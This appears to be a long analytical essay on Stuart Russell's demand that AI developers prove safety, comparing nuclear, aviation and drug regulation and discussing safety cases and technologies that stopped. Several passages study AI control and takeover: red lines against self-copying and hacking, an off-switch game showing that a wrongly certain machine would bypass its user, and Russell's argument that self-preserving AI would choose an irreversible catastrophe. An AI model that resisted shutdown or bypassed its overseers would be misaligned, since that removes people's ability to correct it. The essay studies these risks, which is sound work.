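The story is persuasive partly because everyone who hears it knows that aeroplanes work. If nobody had invented the engine, the FAA's demand would keep everyone on the ground for an unknown length of time, and the advice to choose a better technology would be no help. The breeders would still have no right to drop people in the ocean, but the rule would deprive people of far more. How much we would lose by refusing today's AI systems therefore depends on whether a safer design is available.

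Russell titled a 2024 essay "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", and in his talk that year he called trying to make AI safe a conceptual trap. It assumes that the systems simply arrive, as if an alien spaceship had landed and somebody had to make its contents harmless. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, which he thinks would not need testing at all. The claim about testing goes too far. Even after engineers prove things about a design, they test the finished machine because workers may have built it wrongly or the designers may have overlooked something.

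### Red lines

A rule that developers must prove safety needs a definition of safety. In 2023 Russell admitted to the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only systems that threaten human existence. He later added that safety depends on context and culture, and that the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy.

He therefore proposes red lines, which are clearly defined behaviours that an AI system must never exhibit. His usual examples are copying itself without permission, breaking into other computer systems and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He says a good red line forbids behaviour well beyond the boundary of what is safe, is precise enough for a machine to detect violations, and is easy to defend in public against company lobbyists.

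Russell has made the proposal much more demanding over time. In 2023 he wanted regulators to withdraw a system from the market once it exhibited unacceptable behaviour, and to require a mechanism that could shut down the system and all its copies. By 2024 he wanted developers to prove in advance that a system would not cross the lines, with a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as backups. A company can comply with a withdrawal rule while knowing very little about its model, but to prove that a behaviour will never occur, it must know what the model will do in situations the model has never encountered.

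The idea has spread beyond Russell. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such limits. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from frontier AI companies, later met privately to identify risks that nobody should accept. The Verge Today reports that Russell, asked at a briefing about the red lines, said companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe".

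Red lines make the standard clearer. Russell calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a system might cross none of them and still do great harm, for instance by persuading people to act against their own interests. They also don't specify how certain the proof of safety must be. Russell thinks the required certainty should depend on the harm. According to Stellar Moments, he said an AI system that impersonates a person once a month might be tolerable, but the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year.

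### What regulators require of reactors, aircraft and medicines

Russell often says he is asking only for what other dangerous industries already accept. He is right about who bears the burden of proof, but the standards vary more across those industries than his comparisons suggest.

At the New Delhi meeting in February 2026, he said that nuclear plants in Europe must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, as Mint reported. No single European rule contains that number. The European Union's nuclear safety directive of 2014 tells governments to make sure that new reactors avoid large or early releases of radioactive material, and gives no figure. National regulators do publish figures:

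- Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, in its guide YVL A.7, limits both damage to the core of a new reactor and large releases of radioactive caesium.
- Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, has a target for accidents that eventually kill 100 people or more. It expects plants to meet a basic level, and inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements once a plant reaches a much stricter objective.
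- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk that people living nearby already face of dying in other accidents, and set a similar goal for cancer. Its staff translate these goals into frequencies of core damage and of large early releases.

In their guidance on airliner systems, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency both say that each failure that would be catastrophic must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

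| Regulator | Event | Tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Finland | Core damage, new reactor | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Finland | Large release, new reactor | 1 in 2 million per year |
| Britain, basic level | Accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year |
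| Britain, objective | Accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million per year |
| FAA and European agency | Each catastrophic type of failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

Russell's figure of one in 10 million matches the British objective for a very serious accident. If "failure" means a damaged core, regulators tolerate a rate 100 to 1,000 times higher.

The aviation figure is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to each possible catastrophic failure and not to the whole aircraft. When officials devised it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The officials assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a chance of one in a billion per flight hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the total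 chance of a catastrophic failure is about three in 10,000 per year.

Nobody can verify a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by watching aeroplanes fly, because testers would need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Stellar Moments reports Russell as saying that an aircraft engine must run for 80,000 hours without failure before certification, but the FAA's endurance test for a turbine engine lasts 150 hours. The FAA can accept such a short test because engineers understand how engines wear out.

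Software is a partial exception that helps the AI companies a little, because regulators will sometimes approve it without a numerical proof of safety. Aviation regulators doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a programming error, so they instead require developers to trace every piece of critical code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. But nobody could trace the billions of parameters in a language model to written requirements, so today's models would not pass this kind of check either.

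Calculated risks can also be badly wrong. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American limit for core damage. The reactors differed in age and design, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to distrust a very low risk estimate that rests on calculation alone.

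Medicines have no numerical ceiling on risk. Since 1962, manufacturers in the United States have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks. It accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not allow in a headache pill. International guidelines from 1994 suggest that about 1,500 people take a new long-term medicine before it is approved. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a group that size, so regulators keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale and withdraw it if necessary. They can accept this uncertainty because they can still withdraw a drug after it has harmed patients.

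### Russell's arithmetic

In New Delhi Russell also compared AI with nuclear power numerically. He said that some companies put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, that engineers had privately told him 60 or 70 per cent, and that the industry was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". In the same talk he used a figure of 25 per cent. The factor is simply the claimed chance of extinction divided by the tolerated one:

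| Claimed chance of extinction | Divided by 1 in 10 million | Divided by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 50 million |
| 70% | 7 million | 70 million |

His factor fits estimates of 10 to 50 per cent and the limit of one in 100 million that he had suggested in January. With the limit of one in 10 million that he gave in New Delhi, the same estimates would give a factor of 1 million to 5 million.

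The division also mixes the nuclear limit, which is a rate per year, with extinction estimates that usually cover the whole future or some period of years. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If the risk is the same each year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 per cent a year. Dividing that by one in 10 million gives about 105,000, and dividing it by one in 100 million gives about a million. For a 25 per cent chance over a decade, the factors are about 280,000 and 2.8 million.

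These gaps are still enormous, so the quality of the estimates is a bigger problem for Russell than the arithmetic. Nuclear engineers derive their figure from a list of ways a plant can fail, with a measured or calculated frequency for each step. The AI estimates are the opinions of informed people, and they don't all refer to the same event. Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Russell did not name the engineers behind the 60 or 70 per cent estimate.

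Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explains what is missing with a formula from risk analysis. Risk equals the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. The exposure is clear, since it may include every human life from now on. But the hazard is specified only as "AI", a term Benthall considers far too imprecise for discussing extinction. Franzen is also sceptical, and worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is undecided, and says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be.

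This uncertainty weakens Russell's 25 per cent figure, but his first two premises don't depend on it. The uncertainty also doesn't help a developer who bears the burden of proof, because someone who has no idea what the probability is cannot claim that it is low enough. To meet a limit of one in 10 million a year, a company would have to show that the chance of extinction over a decade is below one in a million. If Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the true risk would still be about one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the limit.

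It is harder to say whether his limit is right. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same method, a risk of one in 100 million a year would kill about 80 people a year on average, far fewer than many ordinary technologies kill. The limit looks strict because people are used to thinking about accidents with survivors. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born will want an even lower limit.

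### Compton's three in a million

Scientists faced a similar question in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and burn up the whole planet. Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's work in Chicago, discussed this years later with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower.

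The story may not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who had examined the calculations, always maintained that ignition was impossible and that there had been no such probability to weigh. Compton gives no number in his 1956 memoir, but writes that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. In both the story and the memoir, those who wanted to proceed had to supply the proof. An estimate of 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times the reported limit. Both figures refer to a single decision, so this comparison does not mix units as Russell's does.

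Compton's case also exposes a difficulty for anyone who sets a very low limit. A calculation can be wrong, and the chance of an error may be much greater than the risk calculated. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It reached 15 million, because they had neglected a reaction in one of the bomb's materials. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), express the general point as a formula:

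P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that its system has only a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster. Reviewers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The second half of the formula is then one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the limit, however good the original calculation was.

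Hardly any argument about a complex machine is certain enough to pass such a test. If Russell means his limit literally, the halt might never end, even for the safer designs he favours. Developers could come closer to passing by offering several independent arguments and by starting with systems that could do only limited damage if the arguments failed. A regulator could also reasonably treat one in 100 million as the target for the calculated risk and demand separate checks on the calculation.

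### The precautionary principle

Russell's rule belongs to the family of ideas known as the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Russell's first premise resembles this stronger version.

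The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until its makers have removed all doubt about its safety protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. Closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal. Sunstein says people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest. A halt to AI might delay medical discoveries, so a principle that prohibits any risk to life would prohibit the halt as well as the technology.

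The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that this objection defeats only a careless version of the principle. A usable version has to state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and which precaution follows. Steel adds that the same version must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

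One version of the precautionary principle that fits Russell's argument would require people to stop an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to end humanity. A delay in finding new medicines would be a grave loss, but it would not end humanity, so this version permits a halt and avoids Sunstein's paradox. Sunstein accepts a special principle for catastrophes, provided that people consider what the precautions cost.

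A critic can revive the paradox by arguing that a halt might also lead to extinction, perhaps because advanced AI would have prevented an engineered pandemic. Steel's method then requires the same standard of evidence for both dangers, so neither the critic nor Russell can rely on an imagined scenario alone. If rescue by AI is as plausible as destruction by it, the principle can't settle whether to halt, and people must compare the two probabilities after all.

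### Aircraft came first and safety came later

The history of flight is awkward for Russell, because a demand for proof of safety in 1903 might have prevented an aviation industry from developing. The Wright brothers had no safety certificate that year. In 1908 Thomas Selfridge, an army officer flying with Orville Wright, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash. The United States did not require certificates for aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Even then, engineers learned much of what they know from accidents. After two Comet jetliners broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal cracked, and so discovered how fatigue had destroyed the aircraft.

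This objection works against anyone who wants every new technology proved safe before the first experiment. It is much weaker against Russell, because learning from crashes requires survivors. The Comet disasters killed everyone on board both aircraft but left the investigators, the factories and the rest of humanity unharmed, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell gives another reason to expect that an AI takeover would be final. He argues that AI systems that want to keep existing have no incentive to cause a disaster from which people could recover, since governments would respond by shutting the industry down. If they caused one at all, they would choose one that nobody could reverse.

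That reasoning assumes a system that plans well and acts to preserve itself. Most failures so far have involved no such system, and developers have been able to study them. A defender of the present path can therefore say that AI is going through its own age of crashes, in which weak systems fail in public and engineers improve the next ones. This fairly describes the last few years, but it would justify further development only if the lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones, which Irving and others doubt.

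The first nuclear reactor is an example of a middle course. Before Enrico Fermi's team started a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, they built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain one. They used measurements from these piles to predict roughly when the full pile would sustain a reaction. They also knew that some neutrons appear after a delay, which would give them time to insert the control rods. Fermi built the reactor in the middle of a large city, before any regulator existed, but he had a theory that predicted the dangerous point. AI developers can often predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they have no comparable theory for predicting the point at which people would lose control.

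### Designs that might pass

Russell's favourite alternative is the assistance game, a mathematical description of a machine that must serve a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions, to leave alone what it does not understand, and to let people switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out the last of these in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Say a machine has a plan with a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30 per cent chance of being worth minus 20.

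1. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
3. If it asks first, and the user stops only bad plans, the average result is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The machine does best by asking, and the off switch is useful to it, because it is unsure what the plan is worth. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, and the user mistakenly stops one good plan in ten, asking yields only 9 on average while going ahead yields 10. A machine that is wrongly certain would have the same reason to bypass its user.

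By 2024 researchers had a system of this kind that could help a player build things in the computer game Minecraft, but Russell conceded that nobody could yet recommend one in place of ChatGPT. He listed unsolved problems, including that people do not act rationally, that their preferences can change, perhaps because a machine has changed them, and that there are billions of people. A proof about assistance games also applies only to a machine that solves the game. Developers who train an opaque network to play the game would still have to find out whether it has learned to solve it.

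Formal oracles are more limited and easier to check. Such a system only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. It can't deceive anyone about what follows from its premises, because a simple program can verify each step. Russell thinks an oracle could have enormous economic value and might be a third option if the only other choices were shutting AI down and letting it lead to catastrophe. However, the answers are only as reliable as the premises. An oracle can prove that a drug molecule will bind to a protein according to some set of equations, but people must still find out whether the equations describe the body.

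The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and includes what people don't know about them.
- A safety specification states, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
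- A verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or that it does so with at least a certain probability.

The AI system itself can remain a black box if the verifier checks what it proposes to do. Developers could in principle keep their neural networks and rely on the verifier for the guarantee.

Critics concentrate on the first two parts. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols and that nobody has a model of the physical world detailed enough to connect those symbols to most of the harms people fear. Proving that a system will never help cause a pandemic, for example, would require a mathematical account of how arbitrary molecules affect human beings. Anthropic also considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible".

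Even proofs about software can fail in this way. In 2009 researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Five years later another group showed that, on many memory chips, a program can change bits it has no access to by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. This violates the proof's assumption about hardware but does not reveal a mistake in its reasoning.

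Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can answer that engineers already work with incomplete models. Aircraft designers, for example, have no complete model of the atmosphere, so they leave a margin for the worst gusts they expect. A world model could include similar margins, and developers could begin in well-understood settings, such as power grid control. This is plausible for a system with one narrow job, but much less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows how to specify which of its effects on them would be acceptable. Unlike wind, a very capable system might also look for places where the model is wrong.

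No general-purpose design could currently pass Russell's test. Oracles and verified controllers for narrow tasks come closest, but they lack much of what companies hope to sell. A government that adopted his rule today would be betting that researchers can extend these methods, and would have to accept less capable AI in the meantime.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's position

A safety case falls between a mathematical guarantee and a set of passed tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer lists what could go wrong, explains why each danger is under control, and attaches the evidence, so that a reviewer can challenge any step.

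A safety case makes the developer responsible for proving safety but does not settle how safe is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody else must decide what risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's version comes closer to Russell's demand for a number, because its argument should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

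OpenAI moved towards this approach in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman said the company now writes explicit safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding it for success. He thought older safety policies had focused too much on finished models and too little on their development. Then, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model.

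This is stricter on timing than the rule Russell gave the Senate, which applied before deployment or sale, though much looser on the standard of proof. OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By this account, the documents that Altman had called safety cases earlier in the month were not yet safety cases in the full sense.

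Russell and OpenAI thus agree that safety is hard to prove but draw opposite conclusions. OpenAI takes this difficulty as a reason to accept the best documentation available and improve it over time, while Russell takes it as a reason to stop. OpenAI's approach makes sense if a mistake during training would be small enough to correct. If it might not be, documentation that admittedly cannot establish safety gives a regulator no grounds for letting the run continue.

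OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further, proposing that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI says that applying the standards will inevitably take some judgement, but does not say who would make those judgements.

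The burden of proof means little if a company can decide for itself whether it has met it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 Max in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

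## Whether unsafe technologies stop because they become untenable

Under Russell's rule, governments would refuse to permit AI systems whose makers cannot prove them safe. Governments might not need such a rule if unsafe technologies stop by themselves. A technology becomes untenable when engineers could still build it but people no longer want or tolerate it.

The claim that AI will stop in this way is an interpretation of several of Russell's remarks, not a thesis he defends at length. Other remarks seem to contradict it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that the momentum towards general-purpose AI "appears unstoppable". In his 2024 talk, he put the cash value of AGI at 15 quadrillion dollars or more, and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as developers approach, making it harder for them to stop or change direction.

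The remarks are compatible if we distinguish the goal from the method. In Russell's view, people will keep pursuing general-purpose AI because the prize is so large, but they may have to give up a particular way of building it.

### Four meanings of "untenable"

A technology path could be untenable in any of four senses:

- It fails in use. The machines do so badly outside the laboratory that engineers replace the design.
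- Customers refuse it, because they are afraid of being harmed.
- Governments stop it after a disaster.
- Nobody can justify going on with it morally.

The first three are predictions, which events could prove wrong, but the fourth is a judgement, and we can't predict from it what will happen. The Atlantic slave trade, for example, was morally untenable from the start but lasted for more than three centuries.

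### Failure in use

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In the 2022 essay, he expected this model to become "progressively untenable in real-world applications" because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. In Go, the objective is simply to win, but a system that recommends medical treatment has to consider what patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and it cannot know all of this in advance.

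One of Russell's own examples counts against the prediction. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he describes social media algorithms that maximise clicks and have learned to manipulate what people want, with disastrous results for democracy. Even if he is right about the harm, the companies that run these algorithms have made a great deal of money, so they have had little reason to replace the design.

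In the 2022 essay, Russell also thought developers would probably rely less heavily on deep learning over the coming decade and return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings. One reason was that the weaknesses of deep learning might contribute to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars. He acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. The decade has several years left, but so far companies have put far more money into large neural networks, and the networks have done better than he expected. In 2022 he did not think general-purpose AI was close, but in November 2026 he said it was one to four years away, according to Mint.

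### Customers who refuse

Russell forecasts that customers will shun unsafe AI, as they would an unsafe aeroplane. He told Sinha in February 2026 that getting rid of safety would therefore not bring growth, and that people will not use an AI system that persuades their children to kill themselves.

Air passengers are unusually easy to frighten off, because they share the danger with the pilot and a crash makes the news at once. Even so, they rely heavily on regulators. After the second Boeing 737 Max crash, in March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, and most kept it grounded for at least twenty months. Passengers flew on it again once the authorities had approved the repairs.

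People are much less cautious when harm comes slowly or falls on somebody else. More than a billion people smoke. Drivers bought leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century because it made their engines run better, while the lead went into other people's lungs. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

The risk of losing control of AI resembles leaded petrol more than an unsafe aeroplane, because everyone on earth shares the danger. A user gets help with her work today, and cancelling her subscription would do almost nothing to reduce her own risk. But she has a strong reason to avoid a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or encourages delusions, and companies have a strong reason to fix such faults. Market pressure could therefore produce systems that are pleasant and reliable in daily use and still dangerous in the way Russell fears.

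### The Chernobyl remark

Russell often repeats a private remark by the head of a large AI company, whom he does not name. Whitworth (2025) gives an early version in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. In it, the chief executive told Russell that no company could drop out of the arms race on its own and that only governments could end it, but he did not expect them to do so without a disaster like Chernobyl.

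At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell added that the chief executive thought such a disaster would be the best case, as NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports. The reasoning, according to Gardels, is that if governments do not step in after a disaster of that size, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible one may follow.

Before the remark, the NZ Herald had reported that Russell himself feared it might take a tragedy on the scale of Chernobyl to teach people the importance of controlling AI. Few of his colleagues shared his alarm at the time.

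What an unnamed executive said in private can't be checked, but what governments did after the real Chernobyl is on public record. In some respects they acted quickly. Within five months they agreed on conventions requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and to help when one happened. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last plants in 1990.

After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet Union still restarted the plant's other three reactors by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until December 2000. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and Russia still operates several. The disaster led to better rules and ended nuclear power in a few countries, but other countries kept using it.

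### Whether everything possible gets built

Many people doubt that any useful technology can be held back for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

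Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities and doesn't specify how people will obtain them. People gave up on the passenger airship, for example, but they still fly. If Bostrom is right, people could abandon large neural networks and still develop general-purpose AI another way, which is roughly what Russell hopes for. The conjecture rules out only a permanent end to the pursuit of general-purpose AI.

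Bostrom's conjecture also sets no date, so a capability delayed by 300 years would still confirm it. He recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which would make no sense if people could not influence the order in which technologies arrive.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued against the more fatalistic view in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She listed technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Her list also includes vaccines against the bacterium strep A, which the FDA banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year.

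The list shows that people do sometimes hold back. It is less useful for predicting what will happen to AI, because Grace picked examples of restraint, and technologies on such a list may have stopped for reasons that had little to do with danger.

### Five technologies that slowed or stopped

In the following five cases it is possible to separate the effect of danger from those of cost, substitutes and weak demand.

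| Technology | What stopped | Main causes | Duration | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships | Regular long-distance services | Danger; aeroplanes as a substitute | Since 1937 | Sightseeing flights |
| Nuclear power | Most new construction in North America and western Europe | Cost; weak demand; fear of accidents | Several decades from the late 1970s | France built many more reactors; China and South Korea still build them |
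| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Uncertainty about danger | About seven months, 1974–75 | Strict limits on the riskiest experiments continued |
| Human germline editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Danger to the child; moral objections; embryo testing as a substitute | Continuing | Three children born in China |
| Mirror bacteria | Plans to create a living cell | Danger; no product to lose | Since 2024 | Work on mirror-image molecules |

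#### Passenger airships

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. Germany never resumed its airship passenger service. The industry had survived a deadlier accident in 1930, when the British airship R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people. Britain then gave up its programme, but Germany carried on. Airships were dangerous even without hydrogen. The US Navy filled the Akron with helium, which does not burn, but lost it in a storm in 1933 with 73 of its crew.

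The Hindenburg fire ended transatlantic airship service in 1937, and the aeroplane, already a rival by then, left no reason to revive it. In 1939 Pan American's flying boats were carrying passengers across the Atlantic in little more than a day, while the Hindenburg had needed two or three days.

#### Nuclear power

Russell says in the article based on *Human Compatible* that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the nuclear industry's growth. He writes that the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. He concludes that people will not get the benefits of a technology if they fail to control its risks.

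The timing suggests that accidents were only part of the cause. Reactors often take a decade to plan and build, so the slump of the 1990s reflects decisions made in the 1970s and 1980s. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, and building costs had risen sharply. The accident then led to new safety requirements, which raised costs further.

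Public fear of nuclear power seems to have mattered less than people often assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* reports that American support for it fell below 40 per cent after Three Mile Island, but has stayed at roughly 40 to 60 per cent since the 1990s, despite Chernobyl and Fukushima. Countries with the same information also made different choices. According to AI Impacts' *nuclear power*, France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy has rejected them completely.

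Some of these decisions have since been reversed. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Microsoft, which needs electricity for its data centres, agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor due to be restarted at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down. Rising demand for electricity made nuclear power tenable again in these places, if it had become untenable.

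#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

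The researchers stopped before anyone had been hurt, because they did not know how dangerous the work was, and they started again once they had a plan for containing it. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the halt Russell wants. It was also easy to carry out, because few laboratories could do the experiments, no company depended on them, and the delay was short. The scientists decided for themselves when their precautions were sufficient, and regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

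#### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes DNA in a way that a person's descendants inherit. European countries opened a treaty against it for signature in 1997, long before anyone could edit an embryo precisely. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of national policies, 75 of the 96 countries with a policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions.

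Sinha asked Russell why people could obey limits on cloning and gene editing but not on AI. Russell replied that the AI companies probably do not know how to stop their systems from doing what is forbidden. A biologist can comply by not implanting an embryo, but a company's decision that its model will never break into a computer does not ensure that it won't. Russell also said that the companies have tens of trillions of dollars to spend and he does not.

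Weak demand makes the prohibition on germline editing easier to keep. Most couples who might pass on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing is more dangerous because it can cause unintended changes. Demand could grow if editing became more precise, and in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to research it.

#### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and few natural predators could control it. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that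 it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had previously worked towards building mirror cells.

This is almost exactly Russell's burden of proof, and scientists adopted it without waiting for an accident. But they thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Nobody has yet had to give up a finished organism or a profitable product, so the agreement has hardly been tested.

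#### What did the stopping

Danger alone stopped work on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, where researchers gave up little by stopping. It had less effect on technologies already in commercial use. Airships disappeared for good because travellers had something better, and nuclear construction slumped where reactors had become expensive and utilities did not need the electricity.

Frontier AI resembles the commercial cases, but so far lacks the conditions that stopped them. Developers have no safe general-purpose substitute, and demand is high. Costs are also falling, unlike those of nuclear power, which rose. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model scores 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

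### What the AI companies stopped in 2026

AI companies had almost never interrupted their own work before 2026, so it was hard to say how they would respond to a serious scare. OpenAI then interrupted its work three times in about two months.

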